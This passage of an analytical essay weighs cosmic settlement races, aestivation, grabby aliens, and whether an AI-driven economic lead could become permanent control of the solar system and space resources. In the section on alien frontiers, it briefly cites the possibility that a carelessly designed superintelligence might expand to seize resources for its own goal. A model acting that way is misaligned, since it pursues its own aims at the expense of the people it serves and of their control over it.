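Hanson is also more hopeful in this essay about what happens behind the front. If settlers left even a tiny fraction of their resources at a few oases, the people there could rebuild and repopulate the region. He says the race selects only weakly against leaving anything behind. The loss would then be whatever the front had burned, plus the time needed to recover. The future of those regions would depend on the values of the people who stayed.

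### Why Sandberg expects little waste from fuel

Sandberg argues that a race would consume less than Hanson claims. He calculates that the mass of one solar system would be enough to send 5,400 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at γ = 3.7, or about 0.96c. His inputs seem to allow ten times that mass of probes per star.

Much higher speeds would not change this. Sandberg's extreme upper limit is γ = 100 million, where collisions with the faint radiation that fills space would start to create new particles. Reaching it would take about a hundred million times as much energy as launching the same probes at 0.87c, a launch he considers within the means of a single solar system. The fuel would still amount to only about one part in 10¹⁴ of the stars within reach.

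Hanson and Sandberg reach different conclusions partly because they imagine different journeys. In Hanson's model, settlers expand in many short hops. If each hop were 100 light years, crossing the Milky Way would take about a thousand generations, leaving plenty of time for selection. Sandberg's probes can travel directly to distant galaxies, so far fewer generations pass and the most reckless settlers have less opportunity to take over. In his 2008 essay, Hanson explicitly assumes that nobody can build a seed that reliably makes a rapid voyage of a million light years. Nobody knows whether that is true. Direct journeys are feasible only if there is little enough dust along the way, which is uncertain, and if machines can still work after billions of years.

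Sandberg's argument also has an exception for races at the speed limit. Extra fuel is useless there, but extra probes still improve a group's chances, and nothing naturally limits how many it might send. Economists study similar contests, in which each side's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals each do best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it, while ten equal rivals would waste 90 per cent.

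Rivals starting with one solar system could not waste anything like half the universe, because they would control too few resources. The danger would come later, when settlers held many galaxies and were competing for a similar number of new ones. It would fade as the unclaimed galaxies ran out, since nobody has a reason to burn resources racing when there are no galaxies left to claim. The worst losses therefore require a long middle period in which settlers have vast resources and are still expanding, but have not agreed how to share what remains.

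Refuelling on the move could make the race more wasteful. A single probe that arrives at a galaxy the size of the Milky Way needs up to about 100,000 years to spread through it. A swarm that collected matter and copied itself along the way could reach every part of the galaxy at almost the same time, and so beat a single probe that had arrived thousands of years earlier. The swarm would burn whatever it passed and throw the remains backwards at high speed, which would make them hard for slower settlers to use.

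Drag is a serious obstacle to this plan, because collecting stationary matter slows a probe down. At 0.99c, a probe that turned all the collected matter into light and fired it backwards would use 99 per cent of the thrust to cancel the drag. A probe with exhaust slower than 0.99c would lose speed overall. Probes could stop to refuel instead, but each stop would take time, and the detours might lose more time than the extra speed saved.

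A group that wants to fill the stars with good lives could also compete with one that only wants to spread, by expanding just as aggressively and turning to its real aims once nothing was left to claim. The instructions for making that switch would add very little to a probe's mass. Even if they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years. Keeping those aims intact is harder. Copying with error correction could prevent accidental changes, but settlers who had raced for millions of years would still have to choose to stop.

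### Whether using energy early is the greater waste

Even a race that used little fuel could be very wasteful if it pushed people into using their resources too soon. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should claim its resources early and then leave them almost untouched until the universe is much colder. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and proposed it to explain why we see no aliens.

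Their argument starts from a limit discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires an energy of at least:

E = kT × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its calculations reversibly, so that it could retrace every step. But errors still occur, and correcting them means erasing bits. If a computer radiates its heat into space, each erasure takes less energy as space cools.

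Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The accelerating expansion will cool it to a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting Earth's mass alone into energy at that stage could support more computing than the whole observable universe could now.

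The full 10³⁰ gain would be very hard to achieve. Near the minimum temperature, a supercluster-sized civilisation would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. A design that the paper describes as more realistic runs at a hundred-millionth of a degree, which space will reach in around 270 billion years. Its gain from the colder background would be a factor of about 270 million, still far more than a civilisation could gain by adding a few more galaxies.

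If settlers planned to wait hundreds of billions of years before doing most of their computing, starting late would lose less than Bostrom's count of lives lost per second suggests, because that count assumes people use starlight as it arrives. Claiming the stars a century later would lose these settlers little beyond whatever had burned up or moved out of reach in the meantime.

Rivalry would make such patience difficult. The whole civilisation would have to agree to wait, and it would need machines to guard its stores against latecomers. Anyone who expected to lose their share would have a reason to use it immediately. In his 2018 report, Sandberg says this could make settlement cause massive losses even though it needs little fuel. He adds that settlers eventually move too far apart to enforce any agreement, so bad early rules could cause waste that nobody could later prevent.

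In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the physical argument for waiting. They say the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum disorder. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. The 2017 paper assumed that the disorder from erasing errors had to go into the background radiation, but a computer can put it elsewhere.

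Suppose a civilisation has two equal bodies of material, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases errors and puts the resulting disorder into the cooler body. The engine can run until both bodies reach 250 kelvin. The number of bits it can erase depends on the two starting temperatures and how much heat the bodies hold. It doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

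The cold background helps only after all the matter within reach has settled to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would then be worthwhile. A civilisation that waited for the background to reach its minimum temperature could erase far more errors than one that exploited every slight fall along the way and so gained almost nothing from the later cooling. A civilisation could postpone even this reason to wait by trapping some of the cold background radiation in an insulated container and running an engine between its own warmer material and the trapped radiation. The disorder from erasing errors would then go into the container, under the civilisation's control, instead of out into space.

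A civilisation that uses energy carefully in this way keeps it as heat, so it can still collect any later gain. The rebuttal therefore shows that early use need not be wasteful, but it doesn't show that a race would be harmless in practice. Letting heat escape into space while space is still relatively warm gives up part of the later gain, and Bennett and colleagues compare this to eating the seed corn. Settlers in a hurry might do it all the time. It is unclear how much they would lose, because the rebuttal leaves open whether the gain from waiting would remain in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

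The rebuttal also gives rivals another reason to hurry. The container trick works as long as there is unused matter to build with, so even cold, inert material that could do no useful work today becomes worth claiming. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe gives an added reason to take control of as much of it as possible.

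## What changes if other civilisations would take the same resources

Bostrom mentions other civilisations only to explain why he counts the stars of a single supercluster. But if they could reach distant galaxies before us, his comparison between delay and extinction would change. Delay would be a greater loss, because a civilisation that set out late would find more of the galaxies taken, while other civilisations might settle the galaxies we never reached, which would make extinction a smaller loss.

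In 2007, a writer on the Bayesian Investor Blog accepted that Bostrom's conclusion would be invalid if most of the universe were very probably occupied already, but had found no plausible argument for a probability that high. Occupation alone would not invalidate the conclusion, though, because it would shrink the losses from delay and extinction together. If others already held 95 per cent of the reachable universe, we could lose only the remaining 5 per cent to either. The comparison between delay and extinction changes more if rivals would also take part of what we would otherwise have settled.

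### Where two frontiers meet

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) works out how two expanding civilisations would divide space if they neither shared nor fought. In this model, whoever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it, because self-replicating probes could fill a galaxy much faster than they could cross to the next one. Both civilisations expand at the same speed, and all distances are comoving.

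Suppose the older civilisation has already covered a distance h when the younger one sets out. Both then advance at the same pace, so wherever they meet, the older one has travelled exactly h further:

distance from the older home − distance from the younger home = h

If neither civilisation has a head start, their border is a flat plane halfway between them. Otherwise it is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilisation. The head start never shrinks in comoving distance, so the younger civilisation can't recover the lost territory by expanding for longer.

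Now suppose humanity sees a civilisation three billion light years away that is just starting to expand, and sets out at once. While the light was on its way to us, the aliens were following behind it. At 0.9c they have already covered 2.7 of the three billion light years. The two sides would split the remaining 0.3 billion, so our territory in that direction would end only 150 million light years from home. Olson's formula for the final volumes gives these results, assuming about a million galaxies per cubic billion light years, which is the density implied by Ord's count:

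| Speed of both civilisations | Share of our reachable volume we would get | Galaxies we would get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3c | 55% | 0.3 billion |
| 0.5c | 35% | 0.9 billion |
| 0.75c | 16% | 1.4 billion |
| 0.9c | 6% | 1 billion |
| 0.99c | 0.6% | 0.1 billion |

Faster ships would always help if we had no competitors, but here they stop helping at about 0.75c, because beyond that speed we lose more to the aliens' larger head start than we gain in range. Distance gives surprisingly little protection. Over a wide range of speeds, Olson finds that our final volume differs by less than a factor of two whether the aliens are just outside our supercluster or eight billion light years away.

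Two visible civilisations could be enough for us to meet a border in every direction. If both were three billion light years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, this would happen at any speed above about 0.76c. If they were on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold would be about 0.29c.

These are best cases, since Olson assumes that we see the aliens at the start of their expansion and that there are no others we can't yet see. Seeing no aliens is weak evidence that none are approaching quickly. If we ignore the expansion of space, a front moving at 0.99c from three billion light years away would arrive only about 30 million years after its first light, so few civilisations would exist at the right time to see it coming. It also wouldn't help much if most species had no wish to expand, since, as Olson points out, a carelessly designed superintelligence might expand anyway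 to get resources for whatever goal it had.

### How much more a delay would cost

The cost of delay depends on how far away the borders are, and so on how common expanding civilisations are. If they arise at a density λ, Sandberg says, a civilisation that wants to claim space ahead of them should concentrate on distances of about:

λ^(−1/3)

Most of the galaxies a civilisation can still win lie around λ^(−1/3) away, because there are few galaxies much closer and another civilisation has probably already reached those much further out. Sandberg describes λ as a rate per volume of spacetime, but λ^(−1/3) is a distance only if λ counts civilisations per volume of space, as it does when he calculates the distance to the nearest neighbour. With one civilisation per million galaxies, λ^(−1/3) is about a billion light years, and the nearest neighbour is typically about 550 million light years away.

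Nobody knows λ, but if every order of magnitude seems equally likely, Sandberg's method gives equal priority to each doubling of distance, so the band from one to two billion light years gets as much effort as the band from two to four. If civilisations are so rare that their frontiers would never meet, a settler can ignore the others and plan for the whole reachable universe.

Suppose rivals travelling at nearly light speed surround us, with borders about 500 million light years away. If we leave a year later, the borders move half a light year towards us. Our territory shrinks by about 3 × 0.5 ÷ 500 million, or one part in 330 million, which is about fifteen times the yearly loss without rivals. By the earlier rule, raising the chance of settlement from 80 to 81 per cent would then justify a delay of about 4 million years instead of 62 million. Rivals therefore make delay much more harmful,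 but a few years still matter far less than a percentage point of risk.

### What our early date might tell us

In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues estimated how common rival civilisations are, using what they call the grabby aliens model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* defines grabby civilisations as those that expand at speeds comparable to the speed of light and visibly change the regions they control.

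The model starts from the puzzle of why our civilisation seems to have arisen so early. If evolution has to pass several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of success rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should arise much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we seem early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. Our date is typical of the civilisations that arise before then.

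The model has three inputs. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. We see no altered regions in the sky, so they infer that civilisations expand at high speed, since slower ones would be visible for longer before they arrived. They set the overall rate by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* concludes that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At Ord's density of galaxies, neighbouring civilisations would be roughly half a billion to three billion light years apart. If we expanded too, we would meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

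The argument depends on the claim that we are early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, perhaps because flares strip away their air, few civilisations would arise in the distant future, and our apparent earliness would need much less explanation.

A deeper objection is to how Hanson and colleagues reason from our own position. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that they implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers of some kind who ever exist. Even in a universe with no grabby aliens, some civilisations would arise early and be surprised by it, and their surprise would not show that a deadline was coming. The same kind of reasoning supports the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because we would otherwise be among the very first humans. Many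 people take that as a reason to distrust the reasoning.

The choice of what to sample matters too. Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a draw from the starting dates of civilisations. If we treated ourselves as a draw from all individuals instead, we should expect to find ourselves inside a vast, old grabby civilisation, where most people would live.

### How much of our share others would take

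The main alternative is the self-indication assumption, which gives a possible world more weight the more observers like us it contains. If two worlds are equally likely beforehand and one has a hundred times as many civilisations like ours, that world becomes a hundred times more likely than the other. This favours a crowded universe, but if the universe were too crowded, another civilisation would already have reached the Milky Way.

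Lukas Finnveden combined the two considerations in 2019. He started with a wide range of guesses about how often planets produce civilisations that spread between galaxies, and gave little weight to rates so high that one would probably have reached us by now. He then weighted each rate by how many copies of our civilisation it implied, and simulated settlers spreading at 0.8c. On average, civilisations in our position got 5 per cent of the universe they could reach. If they had never set out, others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of the territory they got, and the other 36 per cent would have stayed empty.

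Riché's (2025) series of LessWrong posts, *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, uses this as a conservative estimate. One post, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, gives a best guess of 84 per cent, based on the Center on Long-Term Risk's model.

Riché reaches these figures using evidential decision theory, which says we should treat our choices as evidence about what exact copies of us elsewhere will choose. Crowded worlds contain more copies of us, so our decisions have more at stake there, even if crowded worlds are no more probable. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what our own actions bring about, Riché finds that the claim that others would take most of our resources is mostly false. He argues that someone unsure which theory is right should still act on the evidential one, because the number of copies multiplies the stakes. Even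 slight confidence in evidential decision theory would then be enough to determine what we should do, which will trouble anyone who already distrusts arguments based on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes.

### The value of contested resources

Let s be the share of our future territory that others would take if we never settled it. Let H be the value of the whole territory if we use it, and A its value if they do. The value of our settling it is then:

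(1 − s) × H + s × (H − A)

If other civilisations would use a share s of the resources we could reach, then by taking that share we add only the difference in value between our use and theirs. We add the full value of the remaining share, 1 − s, because only we would reach it.

Take Finnveden's figure of 64 per cent, set H at 1, and suppose that aliens would use the resources half as well as we would. Our settling is then worth 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Preventing extinction would be about two-thirds as valuable as it would be if the stars would otherwise stay empty. Other assumptions give very different answers:

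| Value of alien use, compared with ours | Value of our settling if s = 64% | Value of our settling if s = 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Half as good | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Worthless | 1 | 1 |
| As bad as ours is good | 1.64 | 1.84 |

The formula also implies that if aliens would use the contested galaxies as well as we would, then on the total view no value is lost when we lose those galaxies, whether through delay or extinction. Only the galaxies that nobody else would reach still count, and for those the trade-off between speed and safety is about the same as before. If alien use would be worthless, delay loses more value, but extinction also loses the full value of the galaxies we would have used. Bostrom's preference for safety over speed therefore holds in both cases. Rivals can, however, change how preventing extinction compares with other goals, such as helping people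 now or improving the future we would have if we survived.

Other claimants could also come from Earth. Riché points out that the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so another species might build a civilisation after human extinction. If that took 100 million years and the new civilisation had no rivals, it would miss only about 2 per cent of the galaxies we could have reached. If alien borders were 500 million light years away, the same delay would reduce its territory by about a quarter.

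Such a successor may never appear. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a March 2025 discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen found it plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture that accumulates across generations. If so, a human-made plague that killed all humans but spared most other life could still end the chance of life from Earth reaching other stars.

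### Whether aliens would use the stars as well as we would

Other civilisations might do about as much good per unit of resources as ours would, an idea Riché calls the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. He starts from the view that without specific evidence that humanity is unusual, we should expect it to be typical. Selection may also make successful civilisations more alike. A species that reaches other galaxies has probably learned to cooperate in large groups, and those who shape its expansion have probably won similar contests for wealth and technology. If others would take most of the resources we left and use them about as well, whether humanity settled the universe would make little difference to how much good it contained. Riché calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis.

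We do know, however, that humans care about friendship, fairness and, to some extent, the suffering of other species, whereas we know nothing about what aliens value. This difference in evidence may not matter much if moral truths exist and advanced civilisations tend to discover them. But if values depend on a species' history, someone judging by human values should expect human descendants to do better than aliens on average.

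We can also influence what our descendants do. Suppose that work done this century could make the human future twice as good or half as good. A typical civilisation would then fall between those that did this work well and those that neglected it, and there is no reason to expect ours to be exactly average. Someone who thinks humanity is handling its most important decisions badly could even conclude that another civilisation would use the resources better.

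The comparison matters most to people who expect settlement to create more suffering than happiness. They could still have reason to support human settlement if it kept out something worse. On Finnveden's figure, aliens would take 64 per cent of the resources we could settle if we didn't take them. Alien settlement would then have to be more than about 1.6 times as bad as ours, for the same resources, because ours would also bring suffering to the 36 per cent that would otherwise stay empty. The threshold is higher if aliens are rare, because we would displace less alien settlement.

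In *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers how rare other civilisations might be. He advises assuming that planets like ours are rare, though not extremely rare. This leaves some room for the argument that humans might prevent a worse civilisation from taking the same resources, but that argument depends on comparing human cruelty with alien cruelty, and we have evidence only about humans.

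## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent control of the solar system

In Sandberg's races the group with more mass usually wins, so whoever controls the solar system may have won the distant galaxies before anyone launches a probe at them. Since 2025, several researchers have argued that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could gain that control and never lose it. One group might then be able to decide, perhaps within decades, how everything within reach is used.

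In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill outlines the danger that a lead in AI could become permanent. In his scenario, AI gives the leader better technology and sets off an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots. The leader moves this industry into space first and takes sunlight and raw materials that nobody owns. Its rivals may match its technology later, but by then the resources are gone.

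The Sun emits about two billion times the energy that falls on Earth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as humanity uses today. Collecting a thousandth of the Sun's output in space, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would supply more than a billion times what humanity uses today. A country that controlled this small share of the sunlight could build an economy far larger than any other on Earth without attacking anyone.

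### How one economy could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether growth alone could give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If all countries grow by the same percentage each year, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks larger economies could start to grow faster than smaller ones once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output.

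In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts at size Y₀, then after time t it has reached:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

The constant k sets the speed of growth. The denominator falls to zero when t = 1/(kY₀), so output grows without bound in a finite time, and that time is shorter for a larger economy. Suppose economies of 60 and 40 start together. The first economy's output approaches infinity as t approaches 1/(60k), when the second has reached only 40 ÷ (1 − 40/60) = 120.

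No real economy can do this, but the leader would be dominant long before then:

| Size of the leader | Size of the rival | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that each economy grows only from its own output. If countries trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, and if the countries with the other 75 per cent traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

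Davidson thinks a leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share can't itself rise eightfold from 25 per cent, but American output could go from a third of the rest of the world's to eight-thirds of it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

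Cutting off trade would reduce output, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if this cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60 per cent of the total would still have 60 per cent, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. But a leader that depended on a few foreign machines could lose a larger share of its output than the countries that make them, and so lose its majority.

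Members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### Whether rivals could keep up by copying

If the rival in the example could copy every advance immediately, both economies would grow at the same rate and the shares would stay at 60 and 40. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his argument. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A rival could also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

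Davidson also expects most of the new machines to be built outside the United States, even if it leads in AI, because most factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to a German manufacturer, whose workers would then build advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Davidson thinks that would take unusual coordination, perhaps by a small group that had seized power, or by an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

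A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AI does the research, because no human employees would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The argument is weaker for robots, because buyers could copy their designs. A country can prevent this by not selling the robots, but a small country that sells nothing abroad has to build a whole industrial economy by itself.

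A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. Davidson imagined a company that briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and has bought $1 trillion of machinery. That machinery would have to double nine times to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world, or once a month if the monopoly lasted another nine months. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI arrived, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later added that its success looked more plausible if its AI had already improved itself far beyond human level.

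### Whether Earth would decide the contest first

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, divides the contest into three stages. Someone might first gain control of Earth, through superintelligence or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where the prize is a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors that would capture the Sun's energy. If nobody wins that stage either, the contest moves to other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage will determine about 70 per cent of what happens in the long run and the second nearly all the rest. Whoever had the Sun's energy could launch the fastest ships and stop anyone else's, so it would be a mistake for a rival to head straight for another star.

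Davidson has replied that Earth has so much room for growth that the contest might be over before anyone needed to go to space. The simple model supports this. If world output grew 100-fold, in line with the energy available from solar panels on Earth, the country that started with 60 per cent of output would end with almost 99 per cent.

However, that lead might not last. Davidson himself points out that the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would then catch up. Claiming resources in space could make the lead permanent. If a country had 90 per cent of world output when it became possible to use the Sun's energy, and claimed sunlight in the same proportion, it would keep 90 per cent of the energy even after everyone had the same machines. The leader could also make its lead permanent by using its temporary advantage to conquer or disarm everyone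 else.

The second stage could also reverse the outcome of the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that authoritarian countries might build industry faster, because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. China might then pull ahead on Earth while the United States led in space. According to the blog Behind the Black, SpaceX put more than 70 per cent of all payload into orbit in 2025. Semafor reported in June 2026 that China had not yet developed a reusable rocket. It also quoted Delian Asparouhov, founder of the space company Varda, who said that whoever succeeds economically in low Earth orbit "basically wins the rest of the solar system".

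A lead in rocket launches doesn't seem enough to secure permanent control of the solar system. Operating satellites near Earth brings experience and cheaper launches, but it doesn't involve mining asteroids or building factories, and nobody has yet built self-sustaining industry anywhere in space. Once such industry can copy itself, the number of rockets matters less. A hundredfold advantage in the mass sent up equals just under seven doublings, so a rival whose machines doubled yearly could catch up in seven years if the leader had stopped growing.

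### Whether a leader could shut others out of space

A leader could try to keep its rivals on the ground. Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) considers a plan to send self-sufficient machines beyond Earth and then fill low orbits with debris so that nobody can follow.

He estimates the expected number of fatal collisions per launch, E, as:

E = density of dangerous pieces × area of the rocket × relative speed × time in the danger zone

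A rocket's chance of getting through the debris is e^(−E). At present E is about 5 in 10 million, because a rocket leaving Earth spends only about eight minutes among the debris. Moorhouse's pessimistic estimate of E after a runaway series of accidental collisions is 0.25, so 78 per cent of launches would still succeed.

Debris released deliberately could be much worse. At an E of 10, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that one got through. Moorhouse says 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized pieces would be enough, but he seems to have lost a factor of ten converting from kilograms. His formula gives about 59,000 tonnes, roughly thirty times all the payload launched in 2024, and launching it would cost about $59 billion at the price he uses. He also assumes that every piece is the ideal size and every hit is fatal, and he expects the amount actually needed to be 10 to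 1,000 times larger.

Rockets could also carry shields, with a thin outer layer to break up small, fast particles and a thicker wall behind it to absorb the fragments. Other countries would notice hundreds of launches carrying sand or metal pellets and could bomb the launch sites. Moorhouse asks why a leader that could defeat all those countries together would need the debris.

Launching from the Moon would be harder to stop but slower. Loose rock thrown towards Earth wouldn't settle into a low orbit by itself, and a craft that used the atmosphere to slow down might take three to six months. In a discussion of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of his note, Moorhouse says the danger turned out to be much smaller than he first thought.

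He adds that better ways to block launches may exist, and shooting down rockets is an obvious candidate. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models the satellites that the United States plans to use to ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still firing. A rocket leaving for another planet has to go through the same powered phase. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, the researcher Avi Parrack discusses whether the United States could use its lead to "pull up the ladder" by shooting down rivals' rockets. He expects it to build the capability but refrain from using it. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites.

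### Whether rivals would fight or bargain

Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his analysis, but a country that expects to fall from 40 per cent of the world economy to 1 per cent has a strong reason to act early. In the 60-and-40 example, the rival is half the leader's size when the leader has doubled, but less than a tenth of its size when the leader has grown twentyfold. Any strike would therefore make most sense near the beginning, when the rival may also have nuclear weapons that the leader can't stop. Interceptors that worked against a large attack would therefore help a would-be hegemon more than debris would, because they could both weaken nuclear deterrence and block launches.

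A leader could reduce this danger by offering to share. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of vast resources is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of them. Most governments would probably agree, because the first few million-fold increases in wealth would meet nearly all their needs. A leader who valued every extra star equally would be indifferent between the two. Trust is the harder problem, because a rival that accepts 20 per cent has to believe that the leader will still honour the deal once the leader is far stronger.

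Space might not protect the leader's gains either. MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that star systems favour the defender makes most sense when the attacker is light years away, because its information is years old and its weapons take even longer to arrive. Light takes only 4 to 12 minutes to travel between Earth and Mercury, so a rival on Earth could see what the leader was doing there with little delay. The leader's early mines and factories would be few and exposed, and its people would still live on Earth, within range of missiles.

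Stone points out that a latecomer could shade even a finished set of collectors by building closer to the Sun. At half the distance from the Sun, the latecomer would need only a quarter of the area to block the same light, although its panels would have to survive four times the heat. To keep its claim, the first builder would therefore have to stop others from building nearer the Sun, which would require either rules that everyone obeys or a willingness to use force.

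### How large a lead it would take

The value of a head start depends on how fast industry copies itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which factories take two years to build more factories and put three-quarters of their output into expansion, so they double about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that a robot could earn back its cost in less than six months. They think even faster growth is possible, since fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week.

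Suppose two rivals start with equally large industries that double at the same rate, but one begins a year earlier. If they keep growing until they have claimed everything, the results are:

| Doubling time | Time for a billionfold increase | Share won by the side with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 75 years | 57% |
| 1 year | 30 years | 67% |
| 6 months | 15 years | 80% |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 99.98% |

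A billionfold increase would take humanity from its present energy use to roughly a thousandth of the Sun's output. An industry that began in space with a millionth of today's energy use would need 20 more doublings to reach that level. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury would take 31 years, largely because they assumed collectors would be slow to build.

To win 99 per cent, one side has to be between six and seven doublings ahead. If the lead were three months, in line with Bostrom's estimate for today's AI developers, the industry would have to double about every two weeks, far faster than anyone has ever built factories.

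A lasting difference in technology would be more dangerous than an early start. If the leader's industry doubled every six months while its rival's took a year, the leader's industry would double relative to the rival's each year and reach 99 per cent of their combined total in less than seven years, even if both began on the same day. This requires the rival to go without the better machines throughout. The rival could see the leader's industry growing, and for most of those years it would still be strong enough to bargain or attack.

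The contest would be decided in the wider solar system only if it ended on Earth without a winner but left one side with better machines that the others couldn't copy for several doublings. The others would also have to fail to stop that side during that time, by force or by agreement. If doublings take years, the leading side would have to protect its secret and avoid war for a long time, but if they take weeks, the contest could be over before a government decides how to respond.

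## How claims in space might be divided and enforced

A temporary lead in AI would be less dangerous if governments had already agreed how to share space and could enforce the agreement. The main current agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", but other articles let a country control a place without owning it.

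### Control without ownership

In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, described the part of the Moon with the best ice and sunlight and said: "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Taken literally, such a claim would break Article II. But as Nelson and Schuman explain in *Return to the Moon*, a 2026 article in the Harvard International Law Journal, a country could get much of what Duffy wanted without claiming anything. They point to three provisions:

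- Under Article VIII, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects and people it sends into space.
- Article XII accepts that countries may build stations on the Moon, and visitors have to give notice before they come.
- Article IX requires countries to show "due regard" for one another's activities and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

A country that put a nuclear reactor on the best site, as NASA plans to do by 2030, would therefore control the ground beneath it, and its rivals would have to avoid disturbing the reactor. Nelson and Schuman conclude that occupying part of the surface cannot in itself count as appropriation, because the treaty would otherwise contradict itself. Nobody knows how long an occupation could last before it became appropriation. Almost the only precedent is the Apollo hardware, which has sat on the Moon for more than fifty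 years.

The same reasoning might cover a Dyson swarm. A country could surround the Sun with collectors without claiming the Sun itself, since each collector would be an object under its jurisdiction. Anyone who later built closer to the Sun and shaded those collectors might be guilty of harmful interference. Other governments could reply that taking most of the sunlight is appropriation by use, but the treaty sets no limit on the size of a swarm and provides no court to settle the dispute.

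It is also unclear whether the treaty's ban on appropriation covers companies. According to *Property Rights in a Vacuum*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, the treaty does not address the question, and the US Space Act treats that omission as permission.

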